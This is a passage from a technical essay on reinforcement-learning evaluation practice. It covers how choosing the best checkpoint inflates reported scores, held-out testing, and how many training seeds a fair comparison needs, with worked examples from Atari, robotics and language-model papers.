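*CURL* reported a median of 17.5% against 16.1% for DER, and improvements on 19 of the 26 games. It describes its Atari scores as performance after 100,000 steps and does not mention a maximum, but according to Agarwal and colleagues, each score was the highest of 10 evaluations during training. The table in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* repeats CURL's median next to the others and labels them all as end-of-training results. Readers of either paper would have had no reason to suspect that CURL's scores were calculated differently from the others.

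When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, DER's results rose far above those published for CURL. Changing the rule affected the scores more than changing the algorithm did. The researchers conclude that DER is the better algorithm, and that CURL had seemed better because the two were evaluated differently.

Comparing DER's two scores isolates the effect of the reporting rule, since the algorithm and the code stay the same. The best of 10 evaluations may come from a lucky test or from a moment when the agent really did play better than it did at the end. Agarwal and colleagues say that both contribute, but the comparison does not separate them. Their ranking of DER above CURL is somewhat less secure, because their DER used the 10-reward setting and CURL's published setting was 20.

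The second method, from *SUNRISE* (2020), trains five agents together and uses their disagreement to decide what to explore and which estimates to trust. It adds three hyperparameters. For Atari, the paper lists two candidate values for each, or eight combinations in total. According to the paper, the values were chosen for the best performance on the "training environments", which are the same games that appear in its results. Agarwal and colleagues add that the values were chosen separately for each game, with three runs per combination, so the published score for a game is the highest of eight three-run averages.

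To imitate this, they gave DER a dummy hyperparameter, a setting with eight possible values and no effect. For each game, they kept the best of the eight average scores. Any increase in the score was due to luck, because the eight versions of DER were identical. This selection alone accounted for much of SUNRISE's improvement over DER.

The Frostbite scores in *CURL* illustrate how large the effect can be. Their standard deviation is 856, so a three-run average has a standard error of about 494. The expected maximum of eight such averages is roughly 1,900, although the true mean is about 1,180. *SUNRISE* reports 2,027 on Frostbite, against 1,478 for its Rainbow baseline.

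Counting wins does not help much either, because selection alone could explain why SUNRISE beat the Rainbow baseline on 23 of 26 games. If SUNRISE were no better than Rainbow on any game, and the baseline score were also a three-run average, the best of eight SUNRISE averages would still beat the baseline with probability 8/9, which is about 23 of 26 games.

SUNRISE may still have a real advantage. The count ignores the size of the wins, and the eight real combinations probably differ in quality, so choosing among them for each game would be partly useful tuning. The dummy experiment shows how much improvement luck could produce under this rule, but measuring how much of SUNRISE's own score was luck would require new runs at the chosen settings.

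Some choices in these papers favoured the baselines. *CURL* used the best previously published score on each game for human players and for SimPLe, an older method that learns a model of the game. *SUNRISE* also used the best published numbers for its baselines. These choices make the new methods look worse, but they do not reliably cancel the bias in the new methods' favour, since nobody knows how large either bias is.

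### Best and last checkpoints on a simulated humanoid

The robotics benchmark *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) tests a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid on household tasks such as moving plates and loading a dishwasher. For most of the learned methods, the researchers trained three runs per task and tested about 20 checkpoints per run, with 100 episodes per checkpoint. Their main score is the average of the last five checkpoints, a rule they fixed in advance. An appendix also gives the score of each run's best checkpoint.

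The table below compares four methods over nine tasks. ACT and Diffusion Policy (DP) imitate human demonstrations. CQN-AS combines demonstrations with reinforcement learning through practice. DEAS is an offline reinforcement learning method, so it learns only from recorded data. The first three columns of numbers come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from their results for each task.

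| Method | Best checkpoint (%) | Last five (%) | Gap (points) | Gap without dishwasher closing | Gap expected from noise alone, same eight tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACT | 74.0 | 67.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| DP | 61.1 | 55.7 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| CQN-AS | 59.0 | 50.3 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| DEAS | 54.4 | 40.8 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 5.7 |

In the fourth column, checkpoint selection raises DEAS's score by more than twice as much as DP's, but most of that difference comes from one task, dishwasher closing. On that task, DEAS's best checkpoints averaged 97.0% and its last five averaged 27.2%.

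Luck cannot explain a gap of 70 points. Picking the best of 20 equally good checkpoints, each tested on 100 independent episodes, would inflate the score by at most about 9 points on average. Every episode of this task begins from the same state, so no checkpoint can benefit from an easier arrangement of objects. The best checkpoints could close the dishwasher from that state, which most of the late ones could not do.

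Zhang and colleagues describe this as a genuine decline late in training. Performance certainly changed, but two averages are not enough to tell a steady decline from a policy that keeps gaining and losing the skill. Starting every episode from the same state probably exaggerates such swings, since a small change in the policy can turn nearly every episode from a success into a failure. It also means we do not know whether the 97% checkpoints would work if the robot started a few centimetres to the left.

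Without the dishwasher task, the four methods have gaps of 5 to 7 points. Noise alone would produce gaps of about that size if all 20 checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent. But early checkpoints are likely to be worse than late ones, and the errors are probably correlated on the tasks with random starts, where every checkpoint faces the same 100 starting arrangements. Both facts reduce the inflation from noise, which suggests that some of the remaining gap reflects real differences between checkpoints. The comparison in *BiGym 2.0* cannot show how much, because it uses two summaries of the same test episodes. Measuring that part would require testing each selected checkpoint on new starting arrangements.

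The four methods rank in the same order on the nine-task average under both summaries, but the gaps between them differ. DP leads DEAS by 14.9 points on the last five checkpoints and by 6.7 on the best checkpoints. When moving a single plate, ACT scores higher than DP on the best checkpoints (70.0% against 67.3%) but lower on the last five (60.1% against 61.7%). The last-five difference is small compared with DP's standard error of about 4 points, so this reversal is weak evidence of which method is better at moving plates.

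How checkpoint scores are summarized matters more when the competing method is scored by a different rule. Zhang and colleagues also asked AI coding agents to write control programs for the robot. The agents could not see the test episodes while they worked, and each finished program was scored once, on 100 episodes. Programs by Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61% over the nine tasks. DP is about 5 points behind them when scored by the average of its last five checkpoints, but level with them when scored by its best checkpoint, chosen on the test episodes themselves.

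## When is it legitimate to choose the best checkpoint?

Anyone who had to install one of the dishwasher policies from *BiGym 2.0* would choose an early checkpoint that nearly always worked over a late one that usually failed. A policy can get worse with further training, and saving an extra copy takes very few resources. In supervised learning, developers routinely keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation error.

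The last checkpoint can also understate what a method found. If a run reaches a good policy at step 800,000 and loses it by step 1,000,000, the final score does not reflect it. But a good policy is useful only if someone can identify it among the others, which takes test episodes. In the block-stacking example, the team selected a checkpoint that scored 70% in testing, which suggested a gain of 12 points over the last checkpoint. The true gain was only 2 points, from 58% to 60%.

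Choosing a checkpoint is legitimate if the choice uses only information that a user of the method would also have, and if the published score comes from different episodes than those used to choose the checkpoint.

### How well do simple rules find good policies?

Echevarrieta and colleagues used their PPO runs (seven control tasks, 30 seeds each) to compare three selection rules. The first returns the last policy. The second keeps the policy with the highest average over the 50 most recent training episodes. The third, validation, pauses training from time to time to run the current policy on five extra episodes, and keeps the policy with the highest average. Validation is allotted about 20% of the resources used for learning.

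The researchers judged each rule by the true return of the policy it chose, estimated from 500 start states separate from the five used for validation. They did this throughout training, as if each run might stop at any moment. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each rule won, excluding ties. The columns group the comparisons by degradation, the researchers' 0-to-1 measure of how far the current policy has fallen from the run's best.

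| Comparison | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 and above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation beats last policy | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Validation beats training data | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| Training data beats last policy | 44% | 61% | 80% |

The result in the first row is partly true by construction. High degradation means the last policy is far worse than the best one, so almost any sensible rule that can return an earlier policy will do better than keeping the last. The second row is better evidence for validation, because both rules can return an earlier policy. Five validation episodes worked better than 50 training episodes, which come from several successive policies and include random exploratory actions. The average over training episodes often showed a drop in performance late or not at all.

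When degradation is low, the last policy is a strong alternative to a selected checkpoint. While the policies were still improving, validation won only 56% of the low-degradation comparisons with the last policy, and the training-data rule won 33%. After the runs had levelled off, these figures rose to 81% and 58%. When policies are still improving, the newest is usually close to the best, and a noisy test may well lead to choosing an older one.

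Win rates don't measure the size of each win, so Echevarrieta and colleagues also scored each chosen policy from 0, the worst policy of the run, to 1, the best. They divided training into three phases, which gave 21 combinations of task and phase. The median score for validation was at least 0.75 in all 21, and the median for each of the other two rules was at least 0.75 in 20. In a typical run, then, the last policy was rarely very poor. But the worst policy of a run may be almost untrained, so a score of 0.75 can still mean a substantial loss. If returns ranged from 0 to 4,000, for example, it would mean giving up 1,000. The researchers held validation to a stricter standard than the other rules by comparing its choice with the best policy the run would have reached if the validation time had been spent on more training.

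The rules differed more in how much of the training improved the policy they returned. The researchers recorded when each run first reached a policy at least as good as the one the rule chose. For validation, the median time was at least three quarters of the way through the training so far in 19 of the 21 combinations. For the last policy, this was true in only 6. In the other 15, a good part of the training had typically not improved the returned policy, either because performance had declined or because the run had continued long after performance levelled off.

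These results may overstate the accuracy of validation and the training-data rule, because the researchers chose the settings that made each most accurate, apparently on the same runs. The last-policy rule has no settings to tune, so this doesn't affect it. With 210 runs, the overstatement is probably small. A bigger limitation is that all the runs used PPO on simulated control tasks. The researchers expect their conclusions to hold for other algorithms that degrade similarly, but that still needs testing.

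The study measures the true quality of the chosen policy, not the bias of the score used to choose it. Rankings based on five episodes correlated at 0.84 to 0.98 with rankings based on 500, because the policies in a run range from untrained to competent. Five episodes are a much weaker guide among the nearly equal policies at the top, and the highest of many five-episode averages will usually overestimate the policy's true performance. The results support choosing a policy by validation but do not justify publishing its validation score.

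### Keeping the choice and the score apart

To select a checkpoint soundly, the block-stacking team could decide before training how long to train, when to save checkpoints, how many episodes to test each one on, and how to break ties. Without a fixed schedule, it could keep training until a high score appeared, or test more often around a promising peak.

The exact schedule matters less than having one. Suppose the checkpoints have an average true success rate of 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the team can afford 1,000 selection episodes. The formulas for noisy scores then give these expected results:

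| Schedule | Real gain over the average checkpoint | Overstatement in the winning score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 checkpoints, 200 episodes each | 4.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 10 checkpoints, 100 episodes each | 5.4 points | 5.4 points |
| 20 checkpoints, 50 episodes each | 5.4 points | 10.8 points |
| 40 checkpoints, 25 episodes each | 4.8 points | 19.3 points |

Selecting from 20 checkpoints instead of 10 yields an equally good checkpoint, but the selected checkpoint's score is inflated twice as much. A checkpoint can therefore be well chosen even if its score is badly inflated.

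During selection, every checkpoint should be tested on the same starting arrangements of blocks, so that none is chosen because its arrangements were easier. Echevarrieta and colleagues fixed the start states for this reason. They note that Stable Baselines3 draws new ones at each evaluation by default.

The team also publishes the rule and applies it to every method it compares, using the same numbers of checkpoints and episodes. Without a published rule, a gap between results can be hard to explain. In *ReBRAC-v2*, Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026) re-ran a rival method called FAC with its released code and settings, and it averaged 50.2 on 50 simulated tasks, compared with the published 60.3. FAC's developers had not described their checkpoint selection clearly enough to reconstruct it, so the ten-point gap could come from the selection rule, a software difference, chance or something else.

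After selection, the team runs the chosen checkpoint once on fresh episodes and publishes that result. With 200 episodes and a true success rate of 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. If the result is disappointing, the team cannot try the runner-up on the same episodes and publish the higher score, because that would turn the test episodes into a second selection set.

Finally, the team accounts for the extra episodes used to select a checkpoint. A thousand episodes may run quickly in a simulator, but on a physical robot they would take almost 17 hours at one minute each. A rival method that skips selection should get an equivalent amount of extra training. To evaluate the method and not just one model, the team repeats the whole procedure for every training run and averages the fresh scores.

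### A selection rule inside the algorithm

TD7, introduced in *For SALE*, has checkpoint selection built in. It extends TD3, which normally updates its policy after every step, so no single policy produces a whole episode. TD7 instead keeps the policy fixed for several assessment episodes. If the policy does better than the stored checkpoint, it becomes the new checkpoint. TD7 then does the training it postponed. At test time, it uses the checkpoint rather than the current policy.

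The assessment episodes also serve as training data, so selection needs no extra interaction with the environment. However, a fixed policy collects less varied data and takes longer to benefit from feedback. TD7 therefore uses few assessment episodes early in training and more later. Its developers found that even 20 or more assessment episodes did not harm the final policy.

TD7 scores a policy by its lowest return in the assessment episodes instead of its average. This saves time, because the assessment can stop as soon as one episode's return is below the checkpoint's score. It also favors consistent policies. A walking policy that falls over in 5% of episodes has a 64% chance of falling at least once in 20, so it will often rank below a slower policy that never falls, even when the faster policy has the higher average return. That may be a sensible preference for a real robot. But the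 lowest of 20 returns does not estimate the expected return, so the published score has to be an average over separate episodes.

The selection rule is part of TD7, so it is fair to compare TD7 as a whole with algorithms that have no such rule. But a higher score for TD7 would not show which part was responsible, because TD7 also changes how the networks represent states and actions and how training reuses old experience. The developers ran an ablation study, in which they removed parts of TD7 to measure their contribution.

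### The final checkpoint, a late average, or the best of the last five

Checkpoint selection is harder to justify in offline reinforcement learning. Researchers often use recorded data because trying out policies would be expensive or dangerous, and choosing a checkpoint by running candidates in the environment brings back the trial and error they meant to avoid. TD7's offline version does not use checkpoints because it does not interact with the environment.

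Tarasov and Katzschmann defend reporting the final checkpoint for offline methods because it is what the training procedure produces, and because researchers can fix the rule in advance without choosing a window of checkpoints. The competing methods GFP and DriftQL instead use the average of the scores at 800,000, 900,000 and 1,000,000 updates on OGBench, a benchmark of simulated movement and manipulation tasks. Tarasov and Katzschmann accept that such averages can be valid, but say they measure "a different quantity". An average also depends on the number and spacing of the checkpoints, and it can hide a late decline.

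They scored their own method, ReBRAC-v2, under both rules on 50 tasks, with five runs per task. Its average score was 75.0 using final checkpoints and 73.1 using late averages. ReBRAC-v2 leads under either rule, since 73.1 is still 19 points above DriftQL's published average and 21 above GFP's.

More than half of the gap between 75.0 and 73.1 comes from one task, in which a simulated humanoid has to find its way through a large maze. The final checkpoints scored 86.0 on this task, but the average over the three late checkpoints was 32.1, which implies an average of about 5 for the first two. Both summaries varied little between runs, so all five runs seem to have gone from almost complete failure to frequent success in the last tenth of training. Without this task, the gap between the two rules shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.9.

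The final score of 86.0 is the right number for someone who will train for exactly one million updates and use the result, but it doesn't show whether the skill would survive another 100,000 updates. Averaging late scores can hide a decline, as Tarasov and Katzschmann argue, but reporting only the final checkpoint can also hide how recently a policy started to work.

A late average estimates the performance of a run that stops at a randomly chosen point in the window. This helps someone who plans to train the method on a similar problem and does not know exactly when to stop. The average is also less noisy because it uses more test episodes, and it avoids the winner's curse because nobody picks a maximum. But it does not describe a single model that someone could install. Averaging the network weights is a different operation that does produce a usable model. ReBRAC-v2 also does this, by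 testing a running average of its recent weights.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal-Conditioned Predictive Coding for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue for a third rule, which takes each seed's best evaluation among the last five checkpoints and averages these over five seeds. They had found that final scores could swing widely with the seed or a small change in the number of updates, which made it hard to compare versions of their method. The best of five was steadier and usually had smaller error bars. They acknowledge that the rule can produce higher scores than those previously published, especially for methods that fluctuate a lot, and they re-ran most of the baselines under the same rule.

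The smaller error bars do not show that the score is more accurate, because picking the highest score also biases it upward. If the last five checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score has a standard deviation about 33% smaller than that of a single score, but it is on average 1.16 standard errors too high, or 5.8 points with 100 episodes and a 50% success rate. The average of the same five scores has a 55% smaller standard deviation and no upward bias. Averaging would therefore have served the researchers' purpose better.

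The best of five checkpoint scores also doesn't accurately estimate anything a reader is likely to want. It overestimates the final checkpoint's performance if performance has levelled off. It also overestimates the chosen checkpoint's performance, because the same episodes are used to choose the checkpoint and to score it. Testing each chosen checkpoint on fresh episodes would fix the second problem. Choosing every baseline's checkpoint the same way helps, but it still favours noisier or less stable methods.

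How much checkpoint selection matters depends on the comparison. In one large maze, Zeng and colleagues report 78.2 for their method and 35.6 for RvS-G, a baseline they re-ran under the same best-of-five rule. Checkpoint selection cannot plausibly explain a lead that large. They also report 74.0 for another baseline, TAP, but they copied that score from its original publication, and it comes from an older version of the task. The lead over TAP is only 4.2 points, and the best-of-five rule alone could add about 5 points at this level of success.

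Their method also includes a selection step that avoids these problems. The method first trains a network to summarise recorded movements, and the researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest reconstruction error on validation data. This choice needs no trials in the environment, and because the error is not a success rate, it does not directly inflate the published score.

### When deployment differs from the test

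A fresh test measures how well the chosen checkpoint performs under the test's conditions. Selection and test sets usually come from the same distribution. Echevarrieta and colleagues, for example, drew both groups of start states from each task's standard starting distribution. But a factory that installs the block-stacking policy may have heavier blocks or a more slippery table. All the checkpoints could then do worse, and the chosen one might no longer be among the best.

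Let ρ be the correlation, across checkpoints, between true performance in the test and true performance in deployment. Let s and s′ be the standard deviations of true performance in the two settings. If the relationship is roughly linear, then

expected gain in deployment = ρ · (s′/s) · expected gain in the test

where each gain is relative to the average checkpoint. Selecting from 20 checkpoints with 50 episodes each was worth 5.4 points in the example above. With equal spreads, 2.7 points of that gain remain if ρ is 0.5, and none if ρ is 0. If ρ is negative, the selected checkpoint is expected to do worse than one picked at random. This could happen if later training exploited a quirk of the simulator, such as unrealistic friction. A similar problem affects language models when a reward model does the selecting, because its scores can keep rising while human judgements of the answers get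 worse, which researchers call reward over-optimization.

Running more episodes from the original distribution makes the test score more precise but provides no information about ρ. To estimate ρ, the team has to test several checkpoints under deployment conditions, including some it rejected. If it tests only the selected checkpoint and that one fails, it cannot tell whether another would have succeeded.

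## How many training runs does a fair comparison need?

A held-out test measures one trained model, but showing that one method beats another requires several training runs of each. With too few runs, two sets of runs of the same algorithm can differ enough by chance to look like they came from different algorithms.

### One algorithm that looked like two

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO (trust region policy optimization, a forerunner of PPO) ten times on HalfCheetah, a task where a simulated two-legged animal learns to run. They changed only the seed between runs, keeping the code and hyperparameters the same. They divided the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test averaged over all of training gave t = −9.09 and p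 = 0.0016. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large when no real difference exists, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.

The p-value understates how likely this split was. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so a random split puts the five best runs together about 0.8% of the time. The t-test gives a smaller figure partly because it assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. One striking split shows that such accidents happen, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

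In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) estimated how often a test finds a significant difference between identical algorithms. They first compared what they presented as two algorithms on HalfCheetah, with five runs each, and got p = 0.031, but both were the same implementation of DDPG, another control algorithm. They then repeatedly drew two groups from 42 runs of one algorithm. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, found a significant difference slightly more than 5% of the time. A bootstrap interval did so about 10% of the time. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the observed runs with replacement and uses the spread of the resulting averages, so it works badly with few runs.

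Even with a 5% error rate on each task, a team that compares two identical methods on ten tasks has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference.

### What five runs can detect

A comparison should also find the improvements that are real, and statistical power is the probability that it does. Let s be the standard deviation of scores between runs, and d the true difference between the two methods' averages. With n runs per method, the difference between the measured averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). It has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. For this to happen 80% of the time, which is a common target, d has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Therefore d = 2.80 · s√(2/n), or

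n = 15.7 · (s/d)²

A comparison needs about 16 runs per method to detect a true difference equal to the spread between runs, and four times as many to detect a difference half as large. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies the same calculation to a measured spread of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99.

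The formula treats s as known. A t-test allows for the fact that researchers estimate s from the same runs, which matters a great deal when there are only a few:

| Runs per method | Margin of error for one method's average (95%) | Chance of detecting d = s | Difference detected 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | ± 2.5 s | 16% | 3.1 s |
| 5 | ± 1.2 s | 29% | 2.0 s |
| 10 | ± 0.7 s | 56% | 1.3 s |
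| 20 | ± 0.5 s | 87% | 0.9 s |
| 50 | ± 0.3 s | over 99% | 0.6 s |
| 100 | ± 0.2 s | over 99% | 0.4 s |

With five runs per algorithm, we can reliably detect only differences of at least about twice the standard deviation of the final scores. In the block-stacking example, where the standard deviation is about 16 points, that is about 32 points. In a real comparison by Henderson and colleagues, the algorithm ACKTR scored 44% higher than DDPG on a simulated walking task over five runs each, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −81% to 112%.

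Low power also exaggerates the differences that researchers do find. This is another case of the winner's curse, because only the larger measured differences reach significance. With five runs per method, a measured difference has to be at least about 1.5 s to be significant. If the true difference is s, most teams will miss it, and those that find it will typically overstate it by half or more.

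### Small pilots and rare failures

To plan an experiment, a team has to estimate s, usually from a few pilot runs. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to the network's parameters. Five runs of each gave average scores of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and a t-test gave p = 0.1. They calculated that a test with five runs of each had a 51% chance of missing a difference of this size (1,382 points), and that ten runs of each would reduce this to 19%. With ten runs of each, p fell to 0.0037. They assumed a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would need about 13 runs of each for a similar chance of missing the difference.

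A standard deviation estimated from a five-run pilot is slightly too low on average, and ordinary bad luck can make it 40% too low. Colas and colleagues show that a team with an estimate that low might plan 7 runs per method when it needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, more runs in the main experiment than the calculation gives, and a significance threshold stricter than 5%. Few teams will do this, since the pilot alone would be larger than most published experiments.

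Rare failures are harder to allow for, because a small sample may not contain any. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN ten times on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, and calculated several kinds of interval for its average performance. Four of the intervals missed the true average, as estimated from 250 runs. About 5% of DQN's runs on this task do very badly, but all ten runs in the sample had gone well. A sample of ten contains no failures about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ is 0.60. Without any failures, the sample's average is too high and its spread too small, so the interval is too high and too narrow.

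The sample Bernstein interval did contain the true average. It makes very few assumptions about the distribution, but it was so wide that distinguishing DQN from another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap. Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for most comparisons, whereas Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's t-test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. The two groups' findings differ little on how many runs the bootstrap needs, because on PuddleWorld it also took about 20 to work well. Estimating the average accurately took about 30. Even 30 runs can miss rare failures. If 5% of runs fail, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs will include no failures, and a team would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

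A small sample can also make an algorithm look worse than it is, if it happens to include too many failures. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses language models to design new learning algorithms. One of these algorithms either solved Mountain Car with a return of about −130 or failed with exactly −200. The first three runs included two failures and averaged −178.6, while all ten runs averaged −144.9, with eight successes. If the true failure rate is 20%, three runs will include two or more failures about 10% of the time. For results like these, the number of successes is more informative than the average. The baseline failed in all ten of its runs, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck.

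No single number of runs suits every task. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety constraints, reports results from agents trained with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. Three seeds were too few to tell which methods were better. The average width of the confidence interval fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and the paper concludes that most tasks gain little from more than five. But with ten seeds the width was about 5% on the two easiest tasks and still about 30% on three others.

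### Leaving out runs

Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs behind the results in seven earlier papers. Five papers used between three and nine runs. The other two reported only their best runs, the top five in one and the top two or three in the other.

If scores follow a normal distribution, the best three of ten runs average about 1.07 standard deviations above the method's true average, or nearly 11 points if the standard deviation is 10. The three best scores also tend to be close together, so their error bar is misleadingly small. A reader who doesn't know how many runs the team trained cannot correct for either effect.

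Dropping failed runs can reverse a ranking. The five block-stacking runs average 49.6%, or 56.5% without the run that scored 22%. A rival method that scored 54% in every run would rank higher if all five runs were counted, but lower if the failed run were dropped. Applying the same exclusion rule to both methods does not prevent this reversal, because the rival has no failures to exclude. The 56.5% figure is still useful if the team describes it as the average of successful runs and adds that one run in five failed.

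It is reasonable to exclude a run if the machine loses power halfway through training, because the failure is unrelated to the algorithm. A bad score alone is not a reason to exclude a run, and a team that looks for bugs only in its bad runs will mostly find reasons to exclude bad runs. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers sometimes exclude rats that perform poorly, because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers rarely have such knowledge. In one of Patterson and colleagues' experiments, a few DQN agents learned to jump off a cliff in every episode, and excluding them would have hidden a real weakness of DQN.

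Researchers can also select favourable runs without intending to hide failures. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of Atari agents, warns that choosing which seeds to report can amount to unknowingly making many comparisons. A team might try a few seeds during development and keep the ones that work well for the final experiment.

Someone who plans to train a method only once needs to know how much individual runs vary, which a confidence interval for the average does not describe. Patterson and colleagues suggest a tolerance interval, a range that contains a stated share of all runs with a stated confidence. With more runs, a confidence interval shrinks towards zero width, while a tolerance interval settles at the true range of results. However, tolerance intervals require a lot of data. Without assumptions about the distribution, a team needs 46 runs to say with 95% confidence that the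 range from its worst to its best run covers 90% of all runs.

### How much language model runs vary

Researchers who train language models rarely have 46 runs, but some differences are large enough to detect with a handful. In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to use a search engine while answering questions. They retrained a three-billion-parameter model with each of three methods, using five seeds per method. Their own method answered 42.8% of questions correctly on average, and AutoRefine, a rival method, answered 40.4%. Both had a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs. The 2.4-point gap is three times that standard deviation, so five runs per method are enough to establish it.

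Their comparison with another method, Thinker, is less precise. Thinker averaged 42.9%, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.2 to 1.0 points, so either method could be about a point better. Ma and colleagues also report a lead of 1.4 points over MR-Search, which they did not retrain with several seeds. If the MR-Search score comes from one run with a similar spread, that lead could easily be due to chance.

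Three other studies report three training runs per method. *MLToolBench* (2026) trains agents to carry out machine learning projects and compares its method, SPICE, with training that rewards only the outcome. It scores every final checkpoint and does not choose seeds by test results. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant, VEPO, on mathematics problems. *QLPO* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant meant to produce shorter answers. The last column below uses the t-test version of the power calculation.

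| Comparison | Difference | Spread between runs | Runs per method for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *MLToolBench*: SPICE and outcome-only training | 20.8 points | 0.8 | 2 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity*: VEPO and GRPO, smaller model | 2.2 points | 0.5 | 3 |
| Ma and colleagues: SD-Search and AutoRefine | 2.4 points | 0.8 | 4 |
| *QLPO*: answer length, 7B model | 2,503 tokens | 961 | 4 |
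| *QLPO*: accuracy, 7B model | 0.3 points | 0.5 | 37 |
| Ma and colleagues: Thinker and SD-Search | 0.1 points | 0.8 | almost 900 |

These run counts are rough, because three or five runs give poor estimates of both the difference and the spread. A team planning an experiment should instead base its run count on the smallest difference it would care about. Few teams would want to do 900 runs to detect a difference of a tenth of a point. The two rows for *QLPO* come from the same trained models. Those models support the claim of shorter answers, but they are not enough to show which method is more accurate. The researchers draw the same conclusion.

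Using the same seeds for both methods can make a comparison more precise. The three gains on the smaller model in *The Illusion of Diversity* were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the paired runs had been unrelated, the standard deviation would typically have been about 0.8. Shared seeds may have given both methods the same lucky or unlucky prompts, though three pairs are not enough to be sure. Pairing does not always work this well. When Agarwal and colleagues trained one Atari algorithm twice with the same seeds, the results were only weakly correlated.

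The spread between training runs differs from one language model to another. In *WinDOM* (2026), a study of small models that locate buttons and other items on a screen, three GRPO runs from the same starting checkpoint differed by at most 0.9 points on any of three tests. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, three seeds of one fine-tuning recipe differed by 7.7 points, which was more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tested.

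### When each run takes days

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs for coding competitions. Each run of their larger model on pure reasoning took about 44 hours on 256 GPUs, or more than 11,000 GPU-hours. Comparing two methods with 16 runs each would take about 360,000 GPU-hours.

They varied how strictly the reward punished slow programs. Stricter rewards led to fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers, and the share of hard problems solved hardly changed. They report the same trade-off with different seeds at both model sizes. Training a separate model at each of six levels of strictness provides some further evidence, because six runs in the expected order are harder to explain by luck than one difference between two runs.

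*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained each method only once on its hardest task because a run took more than 140 hours. The paper's own method discards training examples that would push the model in a different direction from most of the others. One version averaged 13.3% on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 10.6% for GRPO. A 2.7-point gap between two single runs is significant only if the spread between runs is below about 1 point. The same version had a spread of 1.4 points in the paper's five-seed experiment on GSM8K, which used a different model.

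In that GSM8K experiment, plain GRPO averaged 48.3% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A rival that discards the lowest-reward answers averaged 45.2%, with a standard deviation of 21 points. One collapsed run could explain the rival's results, with four runs near 55% and the fifth below 10%. In that case, the rival usually performed about as well as the best method in the table, which averaged 54.8%, but was much less reliable. A single run would probably have missed the collapse, and the average alone does not distinguish a mediocre method from a good one that sometimes fails.

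### More answers from the same model

Jia and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem, which reduces test noise but does nothing about the variation between training runs.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows how misleading a precise measurement of one model can be. It compared GRPO with Cue-GRPO, a variant that gives more credit to unusual correct solutions, using three training seeds and 256 answers per problem. Cue-GRPO was 1.0 point more accurate with seed 42, the main experiment's seed, but 0.1 and 0.5 points less accurate with the other two. Sampling thousands more answers from the seed-42 models would have measured that unrepresentative lead more precisely. The paper's main claim held up better, because Cue-GRPO solved more problems at least once in 256 attempts with every seed, by 4.4 points with seed 42 and by 3.4 and 2.3 points with the others. Seed 42 again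 had the largest gain, which would happen by chance one time in three.

Confidence intervals based on test questions have the same limitation. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), a study of models that describe time series, trained each configuration once and calculated intervals from differences between individual answers. It states that these intervals do not describe variation across training runs. Each main result in *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a study of language model agents, comes from one run with seed 0, although an appendix adds results with two seeds. The paper also notes that a run which stops and resumes from a checkpoint is still one run. These examples show that single-run comparisons still appear in current research, but not how common they are.

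A team with a small budget can at least find out early whether seeds matter. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* needed only one additional training run for its seed comparison, and it recommends making that comparison before testing changes to the method. If the extra run had differed from the others by less than a point, small effects would have been worth looking for. The runs instead spanned 7.7 points, so comparing single runs could not detect such effects.

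## How can tuning favour a new method?

A new method may get more tuning trials than the baseline, settings chosen separately for each task, or better conditions at test time. Extra training runs do not correct for these advantages. If a team tries 50 settings for its own method and leaves the baseline at its defaults, running a hundred seeds per method will make the measured difference more precise but no fairer.

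### More trials for the new method

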